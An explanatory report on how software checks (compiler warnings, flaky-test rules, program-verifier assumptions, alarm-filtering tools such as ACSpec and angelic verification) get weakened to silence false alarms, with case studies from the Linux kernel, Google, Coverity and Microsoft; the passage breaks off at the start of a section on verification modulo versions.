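# Weakening Checks to Silence False Alarms in Software Verification and AI Evaluation

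## What does it mean to weaken a check, and why do false alarms lead to it?

Software developers use checks, procedures that examine a system and return pass or fail. A check may be a rule of static analysis (the examination of program code without running it), a mathematical proof about a program, a test that runs the program on chosen inputs or, for an AI system, an evaluation task together with its scoring. Every check enforces a specification, which states what the system must do and under which conditions. A check can raise a false alarm (false positive), a failure or warning where there is no defect, or it can miss a defect by passing it (false negative). Developers who meet too many false alarms often weaken the check by changing it so that some behaviour it would have failed now passes, whether or not that behaviour is a defect.

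### A one-line exception in the Linux kernel

Overlayfs is the part of the Linux kernel that lays one directory tree over another, so that changes go into the upper layer and the lower one stays intact. When it copies a file into the upper layer, it also copies the file's extended attributes, which are named pieces of metadata. One function copies these attributes in a loop and then returns an error code. Caputo (2015), in *ovl: use a minimal buffer in ovl_copy_xattr*, rewrote the loop to use less memory and removed a line that set the variable `error` before the loop. A compiler may warn about such code because it cannot easily establish that the loop always runs at least once. Here the warning would have been spurious, since the function reached the loop only when there was an attribute to copy, and every path through the loop set the variable. Caputo changed the declaration from `int error;`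 to `int uninitialized_var(error);`, using a macro meant to silence this warning. A suppression is a comment, annotation or configuration entry that tells a tool not to report a given warning.

Ten months later, Szeredi (2016), in *ovl: don't copy up opaqueness*, fixed an unrelated bug. Overlayfs had been copying one of its own private markers along with the other attributes, which made some files disappear after a remount. Szeredi added two lines at the top of the loop to skip private attributes. This fixed the disappearing files, but when all of a file's attributes were private, the loop now finished without setting `error`, and the function returned an uninitialized value. A warning about `error` would now have been correct, but the suppression still silenced it.

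The bug stayed in the kernel for nearly four years. Shui (2020), in *overlayfs: initialize error in ovl_copy_xattr*, fixed it by replacing the macro with `int error = 0;`. Shui explained that one caller turns the returned value into a pointer, so the kernel may then access invalid memory. A week later, Potapenko (2020), in *ovl: explicitly initialize error in ovl_copy_xattr()*, reported the same bug from a kernel running Docker, and had also seen it on a real machine with a much older kernel.

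Kernel developers at first disagreed about which change caused the bug. Potapenko guessed that it was as old as the annotation, and Cook (2020), reviewing that report, traced it to the 2015 patch. The fix that Szeredi merged attributes it to the 2016 change instead. The code supports this, because every path in the 2015 version set the variable, so Caputo's suppression was harmless when it was written.

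Within hours of that report, Cook (2020), in *Remove uninitialized_var() macro*, proposed deleting the macro from the whole kernel because it "papers over real bugs" or could do so in future. Most of its roughly 300 uses no longer silenced anything on a then-current compiler. Cook (2020), in *compiler: Remove uninitialized_var() macro*, adds that kernel developers had just disabled the underlying warning altogether, in version 5.7. The kernel documentation that Linus Torvalds merged with the series advises developers to initialize the variable instead. Initializing removes the unpredictable behaviour, but it also stops the warning for good, and someone must choose the right value. Potapenko had proposed an error code where Shui chose zero, the code for success.

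### The five parts of a check

A suppression is only one way to weaken a check. Five parts of a check are open to change.

The required property is what must be true of the system. A developer whose test requires a total of exactly 19.99, but who gets 19.98, can rewrite the test to accept any positive number. Vendors weaken checks on a larger scale. Coverity, which sells a static analysis tool, gave up for many years on rules that flag concurrency errors, which are faults in how simultaneous parts of a program interact. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block and colleagues, 2010) reports that these errors were not too difficult to find but were hard to explain to many users.

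A check can also be weakened by reducing the cases it covers, which are the inputs, files or tests to which the property applies. Google has a tool that watches for flaky tests, which both pass and fail on the same code. When a test becomes too flaky, the tool quarantines it, removing it from the tests that code must pass before it can be submitted, and files a bug for the test's owners. Micco (2016) acknowledges in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* that quarantine could easily mask a real bug in the code under test.

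An assumption is a condition that the checker takes as true without proof, often about the environment in which the program will run. Suppose a function divides a customer's spending by their number of orders, and an analyser warns that this number may be zero. If the developer adds a precondition that every customer has at least one order, the analyser stops giving the warning, even if some customers have no orders.

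A check can be weakened in the harness, the code around a test or evaluation that sets up the task, runs the system and collects the result. For example, many build scripts stop when a command reports failure. Adding `|| true` after the test command makes the script continue as if the tests had passed, even when they fail.

The remaining part of a check is the rule that turns a result into a verdict. In AI evaluation, a grader, which may be a program, model or person, decides whether a result counts as a pass. In ordinary testing, the rule may involve retries. Micco writes that developers at Google could mark a test as flaky, after which it reported a failure only when it failed three times in a row. How well this rule catches a defect depends on how often the defect makes the test fail. If a test fails on a given run with probability p, and runs are independent, it fails three times in a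 row with probability p³. A defect that breaks the test on every run has p = 1, so the rule still catches it, but only after three runs. A defect that breaks the test in one run out of ten now produces a reported failure about once in a thousand attempts. Timing faults tend to be intermittent like this, so the rule filters out a whole class of real bugs along with random noise.

### Correction and narrowing

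Weakening a check lets some behaviours pass that used to fail. This can improve the check, as when a test demands a result that the specification never required. If none of the behaviours that now pass is a real defect, the change is a correction, because it removes only false alarms. If at least one is a real defect, the change is a narrowing, because it removes true alarms too. People narrow checks because doing so usually removes false alarms as well.

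The person making the change sees very little of R. They see one alarm, or perhaps a few, and decide based on whether those are spurious. The rest of R consists of inputs nobody has tried and versions of the program nobody has written yet. In the overlayfs case, the exception covered the variable in every later version of the function. Changes to the code turned the exception from a correction in 2015 into a narrowing by 2016, although nobody had edited the exception itself.

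Both kinds of change also give the same feedback: the warning goes away and the build passes, with nothing to signal a missed defect. Bessey and colleagues describe a fault that made their own early research tool ignore most uses of arrays. It remained for more than nine months, even though they had built the tool and had good reason to notice.

People also mistake correct alarms for false ones. At sales trials, Coverity's staff heard programmers confidently reject correct reports. One said that a loop body could not be dead code because a loop always executes at least once, but the body of that loop never ran. Another wrongly insisted that the C standard permits writing one element past the end of an array. Bessey and colleagues say that such obvious mistakes are uncommon, but that users commonly labelled a report they did not understand as a false positive and looked no further. A programmer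 who then suppresses the report believes the suppression is a correction.

### Who pays for an alarm

Every alarm takes somebody's time, whether or not it is true. *Root Causing Flaky Tests in a Large-Scale Industrial Setting* describes developers who often spend hours on an occasional failure, only to discover that it is unrelated to their change. According to Micco's figures from 2016, about 1.5% of all test runs at Google gave a flaky result. An average project had around 1,000 tests, all of which had to pass before a release, so about 15 would probably fail for no good reason. If such failures were independent, a faultless project had less than a one in a million chance of passing every test at the first attempt. When a test that had been passing began to fail, a flaky test was involved about 84% of the time. Flaky tests can fail for real reasons too, so this does not mean that 84% of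 new failures were false, but a developer who dismissed every new failure would have been right often enough to keep doing it. Micco reports that developers did dismiss failures as flaky and later found that their code was broken.

A blocked build delays work immediately, but a missed defect does no harm until it surfaces, perhaps years later, and then it often harms someone else. The Coverity account is the best description of these incentives, though it is dated: it appeared in February 2010 and covers the years since 2002, when the company began to sell the tool. The engineer who ran the tool in the nightly build was often not the person who suffered if the checked code broke. For many of these engineers, success meant only that every tool finished with a successful exit code. Some programmers, shown a clear memory error in important code, replied that the program would crash and they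 would get a call.

Managers wanted the number of reported errors to fall over time, so they had their own reason to prefer a tool that reported fewer. At one company, version 2.4 of Coverity's tool found about 2,400 errors, and the staff fixed about 1,200 of them. The company then upgraded to version 3.6, which reported 3,600 errors, and the manager was furious. Some customers responded to such increases by never upgrading. Others upgraded and then rolled back, which weakened the check in the strict sense, because errors that the newer version had reported now passed.

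Developers can have reasons other than carelessness for weakening a check. For *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, Johnson, Song and colleagues (2013) interviewed 20 developers, of whom 16 were professionals at one large company and four were graduate students with industry experience. All 20 thought such tools worth using. Fourteen complained about the tools' output, including the volume of warnings and the false positives among them, and 19 said that many tools do not explain what the problem is, why it is a problem or what to do about it. So a good part of the pressure to weaken checks comes from true warnings that developers cannot understand. The sample is small and contains only people who had used these tools, some of whom had also built them. The counts therefore show which complaints exist but are weak evidence of how common they are among developers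 at large.

In the interviews, most participants also wanted to suppress a particular warning temporarily, but their tools offered only a permanent comment in the code or a switch that turned off a whole category of warnings. One developer was afraid of forgetting to turn a warning back on. Another wanted to record a judgement with the exception, for instance that the warning is harmless now but may matter if certain conditions change. The overlayfs function lacked an exception of this kind, with a note saying that `error` is safe as long as every pass through the loop sets it.

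### The case for silencing

A serious argument for weakening checks is that users stop reading a tool's reports when too many are false. Bessey and colleagues call "No Check = No Bug" the first law of bug finding, because a tool finds nothing in code it does not examine, but a tool whose reports go unread is not much better. In their experience, a false-positive rate above 30% easily led users to ignore the tool, and true bugs got lost among the false ones. New users tended to dismiss the tool if the first few reports they saw (the paper suggests three) were false. The company aimed for a rate under 20% in its established rules, and typically chose to raise fewer false alarms when the alternative was to find more bugs. These thresholds come from the working experience of a company with about 700 customers and a product to sell, not from a controlled study.

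In a hypothetical example, a checker raises 100 alarms, half of them true, and after a week nobody reads them. Its makers then remove 40 false alarms and, unavoidably, 10 true ones. Of the remaining 50 alarms, 80% are true, and developers read them all and fix 40 defects, where before they fixed almost none. By the definition above, this change is a narrowing, but it is also a clear gain. The same reasoning applies to test suites. *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies of Flaky Tests* (2021) describes developers who lose trust in their tests, disregard the results and integrate features that contain real failures. A team that keeps every noisy test because it believes no check should ever be weakened may end up ignoring real failures in the same way.

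The argument depends on knowing which alarms are false, and the usual evidence for that is what users say. Bessey and colleagues saw even true errors start a spiral of distrust. Users labelled reports they could not follow as false, trusted the tool less, and then more readily labelled the next complicated report false. Because of this spiral, Bessey and colleagues stopped expecting better technology to eliminate false positives. A vendor who tunes a tool against such labels will remove some alarms because they are wrong and others because they are hard to explain. Coverity knowingly removed alarms that were hard to explain, and abandoned whole analyses whose reports users might not have understood.

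## How can an added assumption hide a real bug from a program verifier?

The rules of program verification are precise enough to work out what an added assumption removes from a check. A program verifier tries to prove that a program meets its specification on every permitted input. The verifier typically turns the program and its specification into one logical expression and passes it to a theorem prover (Barnett and Leino, 2005, *Weakest-Precondition of Unstructured Programs*). If the prover can prove the expression, the program counts as correct.

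### Checking one procedure at a time

Many verifiers are modular, meaning they check each procedure without looking inside the procedures it calls. They use contracts in place of those procedures' code. A procedure's contract consists of a precondition, which must hold when the procedure is called, and a postcondition, which holds when it returns.

A verifier proves each condition in a procedure's contract in one place and assumes it in another. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the verifier must prove a procedure's precondition at every call, and it assumes the precondition inside the procedure's body. It must prove the postcondition just before the procedure returns, and it assumes the postcondition in the caller's code after the call. It must also prove some conditions that the programmer didn't write, such as that a divisor is not zero and that an array index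 lies within the array. Sireum's *assume guarantee reasoning*, which documents a verifier called Logika, explains that a body may rely on its precondition because the verifier checks every call.

Checking procedures one at a time also produces many false alarms. When a procedure has no precondition, the verifier must consider every input that the language allows, including inputs that no caller would pass. *Almost-Correct Specifications* (Blackshear and Lahiri, 2013) points out that even a fully precise verifier raises these false alarms, because the specification is incomplete. The obvious remedy is to write down the missing assumption, and it is often the right one.

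### Assert, assume and the weakest precondition

Verifiers usually translate a program into a small intermediate language before analyzing it. This language includes the statements `assert f` and `assume f`, where f is a condition on the program's variables. If f is true, neither statement does anything. *Efficient weakest preconditions* (Leino, 2004) explains that if f is false, `assert f` makes the execution go wrong, whereas `assume f` blocks it, so that the execution does not continue. A verifier looks for executions that go wrong and disregards those that block.

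The weakest precondition of a statement s for a condition q, written wp(s, q), describes all the starting states from which s cannot go wrong and can only finish in a state where q holds. The tool computes it backwards, from the end of the program to the start:

| Statement | wp(statement, q) |
|---|---|
| x := e | q, with e in place of x |
| assert f | f and q |
| assume f | (not f) or q |
| s; t | wp(s, wp(t, q)) |
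| if c then s else t | wp(s, q) when c holds, wp(t, q) when it does not |

To verify a procedure, the tool computes wp(body, true) and checks whether the result holds for every input. If it does not, at least one assertion can fail.

The earlier function divides a customer's spending by their number of orders. The verifier places `assert orders ≠ 0` before the division, and the weakest precondition is "orders ≠ 0". An input with no orders violates this, so the verifier raises an alarm. If the developer adds `assume orders ≠ 0` at the top, the rule for assume changes the precondition to "(orders = 0) or (orders ≠ 0)". This holds for every number, so the function passes, even though the verifier has not checked whether customers without orders exist.

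Verifiers need `assume` statements. Leino encodes `if B then S else T` as a free choice between `assume B; S` and `assume not B; T`, which confines each branch to the states that can enter it. A procedure call becomes an `assert` of the precondition followed by an `assume` of the postcondition. The branch condition justifies the assumption in the first case, and a proof elsewhere justifies it in the second. An assumption that a developer adds by hand may have no justification.

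The extreme case is `assume false`. By the rule, wp(assume false, q) is "(not false) or q", which is true whatever q is. Any program that begins with `assume false` therefore verifies, because no execution gets past the first statement. For example, one lemma in the Dafny guide states that clearing the lowest bit of a 32-bit number never makes the number larger. Dafny cannot prove the lemma in the form given, so its body is `assume false`, which lets the guide's examples pass their automatic check. The lemma is true, but a false one would have passed too.

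Developers rarely write `assume false` by accident, but they can write two assumptions that together have the same effect. OpenJML's *Assume Statements*, a tutorial page for a verifier of Java programs, shows a method that assumes i > 0, then assumes i < 0, and then asserts false. The verifier reports no error because every integer satisfies the weakest precondition, "i ≤ 0 or i ≥ 0 or false". The tutorial adds that the conflict may be harder to see in practice, since the first assumption might come from the method's precondition.

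An assumption can also hide a bug without contradicting anything. Another method in the tutorial searches an array for a zero by increasing an index i in an endless loop. An assume statement inside the loop states that i is always within the array, so the verifier proves that the method returns the position of a zero. If the array contains no zero, the real program reads past the end and crashes. The assumption is true on most inputs that a developer would try, and every line of the method stays reachable, so the proof looks normal.

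### Two meanings of "weaken"

Logicians call one condition weaker than another if it follows from the other, and so holds in at least as many states. For example, "x > 0" is weaker than "x > 10". This terminology causes confusion because strengthening a precondition weakens the check.

Verification theory expresses the whole claim about a program S as {P} S {Q}, which means that if S starts in a state where P holds and it finishes, then Q holds at the end. Torlak's lecture slides, *Reasoning about Programs II*, give the rule for deriving one such claim from another. If {P1} S {Q1} holds, P implies P1, and Q1 implies Q, then {P} S {Q} also holds. The derived claim has a stronger precondition and a weaker postcondition, and it cannot guarantee more about the program than the claim it follows from.

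Suppose a sorting procedure must return, for every list, the same items in ascending order. A developer can weaken this claim by adding a precondition that the list has no duplicates, which allows a procedure that loses duplicates to pass. The developer can also weaken the postcondition to require only that the output is in ascending order, which allows a procedure that always returns an empty list to pass.

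Some published specifications have weak postconditions of this sort. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) audits specifications for verified code generation in Lean, a language for writing programs and machine-checked proofs, and lists issues in the ground-truth specifications of 80 benchmark entries. An empty output satisfies one of these specifications, because the requirement applies only under a condition that an empty output never meets. Another constrains whether the output characters are uppercase or lowercase, but not which characters they are. Not all 80 specifications are too weak, since at least one wrongly requires a delimiter after the only element of a one-element list.

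In this report, weakening a check means weakening the whole claim. Blackshear and Lahiri instead use "weaken" for deleting conditions from a specification's precondition, which makes the check stricter and can bring alarms back.

### Fewer alarms, more unreachable code

Blackshear and Lahiri state the general effect of an assumption as a short lemma. Let C be a set of clauses, the conditions that together make up a precondition. Fail(C) is the set of assertions that can fail on some input that meets every clause in C. Dead(C) is the set of places in the procedure that no such input reaches. If C1 ⊆ C2, so that C2 contains all the clauses of C1 and perhaps more, then

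Fail(C2) ⊆ Fail(C1) and Dead(C1) ⊆ Dead(C2).

Adding clauses can only shrink Fail, the set of failing assertions, or leave it unchanged, and can only enlarge Dead, the set of unreachable places, or leave it unchanged. This is because an added clause can rule out inputs but never permits new ones. An assertion is in Fail if at least one permitted input makes it fail, so ruling out inputs can remove assertions from Fail but can't add any. A place is in Dead if no permitted input reaches it, which remains true when there are fewer inputs. The lemma concerns conditions on inputs, but the same argument works for an assume statement in the middle of a body, which rules out executions instead.

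Assumptions are a convenient way to get rid of alarms because, within the procedure, adding one never triggers a new alarm. The developer sees the output improve or stay the same. The lemma applies to both true and false alarms, so a new assumption can remove either kind. The growing set of unreachable places may be a clue that a true alarm has disappeared, but a verifier that reports only failing assertions does not show that set.

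### The double-free example

Blackshear and Lahiri illustrate this with a simplified version of a real C program. Its procedure receives two pointers, `c` and `buf`, and a command, `cmd`, and must release the memory behind each pointer once. Releasing the same memory twice is a serious error called a double free. In outline, with a label for each call to `free`:

```
if (*)             { free(c) [A1]; free(buf) [A2]; return; }
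if (cmd == READ) {
    if (*)         { free(c) [A3]; free(buf) [A4]; }   // no return
}
free(c) [A5]; free(buf) [A6];
```

The star stands for an unspecified choice, so the verifier must check both outcomes. The programmer forgot a `return` after A4, so when `cmd` is READ and the inner branch runs, the procedure frees both pointers, continues, and frees them again.

To catch double frees, the verifier keeps an array `Freed` that records which addresses the program has released. Each call to `free(p)` becomes an assertion that `Freed[p]` is false, followed by an assignment that sets it to true.

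All six assertions can fail if there is no precondition. A1 fails if a caller passes a pointer `c` that it has already freed. A2 fails if the caller has already freed `buf`, or if `c` and `buf` are the same address. A3, A4 and A6 can fail for similar reasons. Nothing in the code suggests that the programmer expects such inputs. A5 can fail because of the missing `return`, but a developer who has just dismissed four alarms about absurd inputs may well dismiss this one too.

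**The weakest precondition** describes all inputs from which no assertion fails, so assuming it silences every alarm. The tool computes it by working backward from the end of the program. K stands for the condition `!Freed[c] && !Freed[buf] && c != buf`, which means that the program has freed neither `c` nor `buf` and that they are different addresses.

1. The last two calls, A5 and A6, are safe exactly when K holds.
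2. The inner branch frees `c` at A3 and then arrives at A5, which requires that `c` is not yet freed. No starting state can satisfy this, so the condition for the inner branch is false.
3. The star before the inner branch can go either way, so both outcomes must be safe. "False and K" is false. Once `cmd` is READ, no input is safe.
4. If `cmd` is not READ, the procedure goes straight to A5, and K is enough. The condition for everything after the first branch is therefore `cmd != READ && K`.
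5. The first branch, with A1 and A2, also requires K, which adds nothing new.

The result is `cmd != READ && !Freed[c] && !Freed[buf] && c != buf`. The last three clauses state what any programmer would have intended. The first clause appears only because the procedure is broken when `cmd` is READ. It makes the buggy branch unreachable, so the verifier accepts the procedure.

Dropping `cmd != READ` and keeping the other three clauses leaves only one alarm, the real bug at A5. A6 raises no alarm because every input that would fail there fails at A5 first, and a failed assertion ends the execution.

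| Precondition | Assertions that can fail | Unreachable code |
|---|---|---|
| none | A1 to A6 | none |
| K | A5 | none |
| `cmd != READ` and K | none | the READ branch, with A3 and A4 |

Each row adds clauses to the one above it, so the set of failures shrinks and the set of unreachable places grows or stays the same, as the lemma requires. The middle row is the useful one, and Blackshear and Lahiri built a tool that finds it by dropping clauses from the weakest precondition until all the code is reachable again.

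Any procedure, however faulty, has a precondition that removes every alarm. For a procedure that fails on every input, that precondition is "false", which no input satisfies. So verifying a procedure under some precondition is poor evidence that it works until somebody has checked which inputs the precondition excludes.

### Who checks the assumption

If `cmd != READ` is a precondition of the procedure, every verified caller must prove that it does not pass READ, and a caller that does pass it gets an alarm. The bug is therefore not completely hidden, but the alarm points to the call rather than to the missing `return`. A developer may respond by adding the same precondition to the caller, then to that caller's callers, until the condition reaches an entry point that no verified code calls, where nobody checks it.

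An `assume cmd != READ` at the top of the body silences the same alarm without requiring callers to ensure that the condition holds. OpenJML's *Specifications in Method Bodies* explains that such statements are not part of a method's specification and are not visible to its callers. This form therefore carries the greater risk of hiding a bug, although the logic inside the procedure is identical in both.

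Some assumptions must remain unproved within the program. GCC's *Pragma Assume*, which documents an Ada compiler feature, reserves the pragma for facts about the external environment that people must establish outside the program, such as an integer type having at least 64 bits. OpenJML also allows assume for facts too difficult for the prover and as a temporary aid while a proof is under construction. It recommends turning every assume that the prover can handle into an assert, and trusting the verification only after proving the remaining assumptions independently.

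Frama-C's *assume and assert* (2012) describes how the platform, which analyses C programs with several cooperating plug-ins, tracks the status of every property. If one plug-in assumes a property and another proves it, the property works like an intermediate lemma in a mathematical proof. If no plug-in proves it, the whole verification depends on an unproved assumption. The same statement in the source code can be either, so a reader cannot tell which it is from the code alone.

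### Contradictions hide everything after them

The assumption `cmd != READ` hides one branch, but a contradictory assumption hides all the code that follows it. *The Design and Algorithms of a Verification Condition Generator* (Grigore, 2010) gives an example method whose precondition requires both x < 0 and x > 0, and whose body returns x / 0. The verifier reports the body as correct because no input meets the precondition. It raises an alarm only if verified code calls the method, because it cannot prove that the call meets the precondition.

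A contradictory postcondition can hide bugs in the code that calls the method. In Grigore's example, a postcondition states that a method's result equals itself plus one. No implementation could satisfy this, but the method is written in another language, so the verifier has no implementation to check. After each call, the verifier assumes the postcondition is true, which is equivalent to `assume false`, and the rest of the calling procedure passes unchecked. Real contradictions are less obvious. They can arise when a class inherits part of its specification from another file, because a reader is unlikely to see the two parts together.

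Grigore calls a statement a blocker if executions reach it but none gets past it. Both assumptions and assertions can be blockers. Java annotations may include a `modifies` clause, which lists the variables that a method may change. In another of Grigore's examples, one method's clause lists only `f`, but the method calls a second one whose clause lists both `f` and `g`. The call violates the first method's clause on every execution, and the verifier treats the execution as ending there, so it misses any bug later in the method. A developer who dismisses the alarm as a slip in the annotations has no sign that the verifier ignored the rest of the method.

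Grigore found such mistakes in working code by searching for unreachable statements and blockers in the front end of ESC/Java, a verifier for annotated Java. The front end has 1,890 methods in 217 classes, and the search found about 50 issues. Nine were method calls that broke a `modifies` clause, and six were assertions that would fail on any input. Five were inconsistencies in the Java standard library specifications shipped with ESC/Java, which a test suite designed to catch them had missed for years. Grigore concludes that inconsistent specifications are common in practice, but one code base, written by the makers of the verifier, is weak evidence for that. The count may also be too low, because the cause of 12 further warnings remained unclear, and Grigore suspected a complex interaction between annotations in different files.

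ESC/Java also made unproved assumptions to spare its users false alarms. By default, it followed a loop for only three passes and ignored executions that went further. Grigore shows a loop that always runs five times and leaves x at zero, followed by a division by x. The program crashes every time, but ESC/Java never examines the division because every execution that reaches it exceeds the three-pass limit. The study found four loops with a fixed number of passes above the limit. ESC/Java also treated a method without a `modifies` clause inconsistently. When it checked the method itself, it allowed the method to change any global variable, but when it checked the callers, it assumed that the method changed none. Grigore calls this obviously unsound and attributes it to a desire not to flood new users with irrelevant warnings.

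## Can a tool decide which alarms are safe to silence?

A tool can sometimes prove that an alarm is false and then silence it without hiding a real bug. Without a proof, the tool has to rely on a heuristic, such as how simple an assumption would remove the alarm, whether the previous version of the program needed the same assumption, or what developers did about similar alarms in the past. Researchers have built tools on each of these heuristics, and each heuristic tends to hide a particular kind of real bug.

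### Proving that an alarm is false

Static Driver Verifier is a Microsoft tool that checks whether Windows device drivers use the operating system correctly, for instance by acquiring and releasing locks in strict alternation. Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, in *SLAM2*, describe the second version of its analysis engine, which works in a loop:

1. The engine builds a simplified copy of the driver in which every variable is either true or false. Each variable records whether some condition on the driver's real variables holds.
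2. It searches the simplified copy for a path that breaks the rule. If there is none, the driver passes.
3. If it finds a path, it checks whether any input could make the real driver follow it. If so, it reports a defect.
4. If no input could, the alarm is false. The engine works out which condition the simplified copy was missing, adds it and starts again.

Suppose a program sets x to y, adds 1 to x, and then reaches an error if x equals y + 2. A simplified copy that records nothing about x and y can reach the error. The engine finds that the real program could reach it only if y + 1 = y + 2, which is impossible, so it adds a variable to the copy that records whether x = y + 2. The copy can no longer reach the error.

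The rule stays the same throughout, and the engine adds no assumption about the driver's inputs. But the loop may never finish, so the engine stops without a verdict when it runs out of time or memory, or when it can find no new condition.

Ball and colleagues report that false alarms on one widely used class of drivers fell from 25.7% to under 4%. Each figure appears to be the sum of two rates with different denominators. For the old version, 19.7% of reported defects were false and 6% of all checks gave no useful result. The rules and the model of the operating system also changed between the two releases. With only the engine changed, false reports still fell from 51 of 564 reported defects to 2 of 512. For a newer class of drivers, false reports fell from 75 of 300 to zero with either engine, mainly because Microsoft had improved the rules and the model.

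When a false report disappeared with the new engine, the check usually ended without a verdict. The engine passed five of these checks, ran out of time or memory on 36, and gave up on 11. Overall, the number of checks with no useful result rose from 123 to 187, out of 5,727. This isn't misleading as long as nobody counts "no verdict" as a pass.

The new engine also missed true defects that the old engine had found, passing two of the defective drivers and reaching no result on a third. It found two true defects where the old engine had run out of resources. The old engine could also miss bugs, because its approximations sometimes ruled out possible executions. Ball and colleagues discovered this by running different engines on the same drivers and comparing the results. They suspect it explains 64 checks that the old engine passed and the new one could not finish, but they considered it unrealistic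 to investigate every case.

### Assuming a plausible environment

Static Driver Verifier depends on a harness that calls the driver as Windows would, and on stand-ins for the Windows routines the driver calls. Lahiri, Lal and colleagues (2020), in *Angelic Checking within Static Driver Verifier*, estimate that modelling a new class of drivers takes several weeks to months.

ACSpec, the tool that Blackshear and Lahiri built, infers assumptions about the environment instead. Its heuristic is that an alarm is probably false if a simple assumption would remove it, and more likely real if only a complicated one would. For each procedure, ACSpec takes these steps:

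1. It collects a vocabulary, which is the set of basic conditions that an assumption may use.
2. It computes the weakest assumption in this vocabulary that removes every alarm.
3. If all the code is still reachable under that assumption, it accepts the assumption and reports no high-confidence alarms.
4. Otherwise, it drops clauses until all the code is reachable, choosing the clauses so that as few assertions as possible fail. It reports those failures.

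This method found the missing `return` in the double-free example, but its success depends on the vocabulary. In an example from Blackshear and Lahiri, a procedure requests memory with `calloc`, which returns a null pointer when it fails. The procedure then calls an unrelated function and writes to the memory, checking the pointer first only if that function returned false.

With the full vocabulary, ACSpec can assume that `calloc` succeeds whenever the unrelated function returns true. No programmer would rely on that assumption, but it leaves all the code reachable, so the alarm disappears. A smaller vocabulary, without the conditions in `if` statements, can express only the assumption that `calloc` never fails. That assumption makes the branch for a failed `calloc` unreachable, so ACSpec drops it and reports the bug.

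Blackshear and Lahiri measured both kinds of error on two sets of C programs from a test suite published by NIST, the US standards institute, which labels each pointer access as safe or buggy. Their counts imply 351 real bugs:

| Tool and vocabulary | Real bugs reported | Real bugs missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary verifier | 351 | 0 | 123 |
| ACSpec, full vocabulary | 68 | 283 | 0 |
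| ACSpec, without `if` conditions | 86 | 265 | 0 |
| ACSpec, also without results of called procedures | 139 | 212 | 2 |

With the full vocabulary, ACSpec removed all 123 false alarms but also 283 true ones. This was a poor trade, because only 26% of the ordinary verifier's alarms were false. In Coverity's experience, users began to ignore a tool when that figure reached 30%.

Real code contains far fewer bugs than this test suite, so a filter can help more there. On a large body of Windows code, the ordinary verifier raised 15,278 alarms. ACSpec reduced these to 4 with the full vocabulary and 19 without `if` conditions. Blackshear and Lahiri examined most of the remaining alarms, and all the ones they examined were false. Many came from macros that test a pointer for null after the code has already used it. The test is redundant but harmless, but ACSpec counts it as evidence that the pointer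 could be null. The code was old and well tested, so it may have contained few such bugs. The experiment shows that ACSpec can shorten a list of alarms, but not that it keeps the right ones.

### A simple assumption that is wrong

The following hypothetical procedure shows how the heuristic can fail:

```
void cancel(int id) {
    Order *o = find_order(id);
    o->status = CANCELLED;
}
```

The library function `find_order` returns null when no order has the given number, so `cancel` crashes on an unknown number. A verifier without access to the library's code raises an alarm at the second line of `cancel`'s body. Assuming that `find_order` never returns null removes the alarm. This assumption is about as simple as possible and leaves every line reachable, so the tool accepts it and silences the alarm about a real bug.

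If `cancel` tested `o` for null anywhere, the assumption would make one branch of that test unreachable, and the tool would keep the alarm. The heuristic therefore works best when a programmer remembered a danger in one place and forgot it in another. A programmer who never considered that an order might be missing leaves no such inconsistency. Blackshear and Lahiri acknowledge that many of the bugs ACSpec missed were in similarly simple procedures, such as one that only writes through a pointer it receives.

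### Angelic verification

ACSpec examines one procedure at a time. Das, Lahiri and colleagues, in *Angelic Verification*, extend the idea to paths that run through several procedures. They call their verifier angelic because it looks for a reasonable environment in which the program works, whereas an ordinary verifier looks for any environment in which it fails. Their tool does the following:

1. It runs an ordinary verifier from each chosen starting procedure, with unknown inputs.
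2. When the verifier finds a path to a failed assertion, the tool looks for an assumption in a permitted vocabulary that would block the path.
3. It checks whether this assumption, together with those it has already accepted, rules out anything that the user expects to be possible. For example, the user can require that certain branches stay reachable.
4. If the assumption passes this check, the tool adds it and runs the verifier again. If not, the tool reports the path as a bug and stops checking that assertion.

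The loop ends when the verifier finds no more failures. Lahiri and colleagues illustrate the loop with interrupt levels, the numbers that Windows uses to decide which interrupts a processor accepts. One driver routine calls a function that requires a level of at most 1 and then sets the level to 1. The routine then calls a function that requires level 0. The tool removes the alarm at the first call by assuming the routine starts at level 1 or below. It reports the alarm at the second call because the level there is 1 regardless of the starting level.

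Das and colleagues tested the method on 18 combinations of a driver and a rule, 13 of which had a defect that Static Driver Verifier had reported. They gave their tool no model of Windows. An ordinary verifier under the same conditions made 33 reports, of which 25 were false. The angelic verifier made nine reports, all of them true, but missed the other four defects.

One of their examples shows how it can miss a bug. A driver releases a lock twice, acquires it once, and then calls a routine that requires the lock to be held. A counter tracks how many times the driver holds the lock. It starts at zero, so it is at −1 when the check runs, and the check fails. Because the tool is not given the starting value, it can silence the alarm by assuming that the counter started above 1. When Das and colleagues added a simplified harness that set such starting values, the tool found all 13 defects and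 still raised no false alarms.

Das and colleagues also compared the angelic verifier with PREfix, a Microsoft tool with models developed over several years. On ten Windows modules, the angelic verifier matched 54 of PREfix's 68 reports of null-pointer errors. To save effort, they counted all 54 as true without inspecting them. The angelic verifier also found 11 valid defects that PREfix had missed, and raised 11 false alarms.

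Microsoft later built the method into Static Driver Verifier, where Lahiri and colleagues report that it found 112 true bugs. Of 61 reports of null-pointer errors on 192 drivers, 58 were true, as were 26 of 29 reports about interrupt levels on 797 driver modules. But a deliberately broad first version of a rule against using freed memory produced 69 reports that led to only seven filed bugs. Precision therefore depends on the rule as well as the method.

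These figures cover only the alarms that people saw. The tool also suppressed tens of thousands of failing paths, and the high share of true reports does not show that those paths were harmless. Lahiri and colleagues stopped using the harness, even for drivers that had one, because the analysis ran out of time before it reached bugs deep inside the driver. Starting the analysis from each procedure separately reaches those bugs, but they report that it misses bugs that appear only after several calls to the driver in sequence. In the 2015 experiment, the harness had recovered the four missed defects.

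### Reporting only what is new

A team that inherits thousands of alarms may care only about those that its latest changes introduced. Many commercial tools offer a baseline, a stored list of old alarms to hide. They typically recognise an old alarm by its position, type and message. *Verification Modulo Versions*, by Logozzo, Lahiri and colleagues, explains how a baseline that uses only line numbers can fail. Suppose the tool hides an alarm about line 10, and a developer inserts a faulty assertion there, which pushes the old one down to line 11. The tool then hides the new alarm and reports the old one again. Real baselines use more information, but after using one for more than five years, Logozzo and colleagues concluded that it hid too many alarms, including interesting ones.

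Their alternative stores assumptions instead of alarms:

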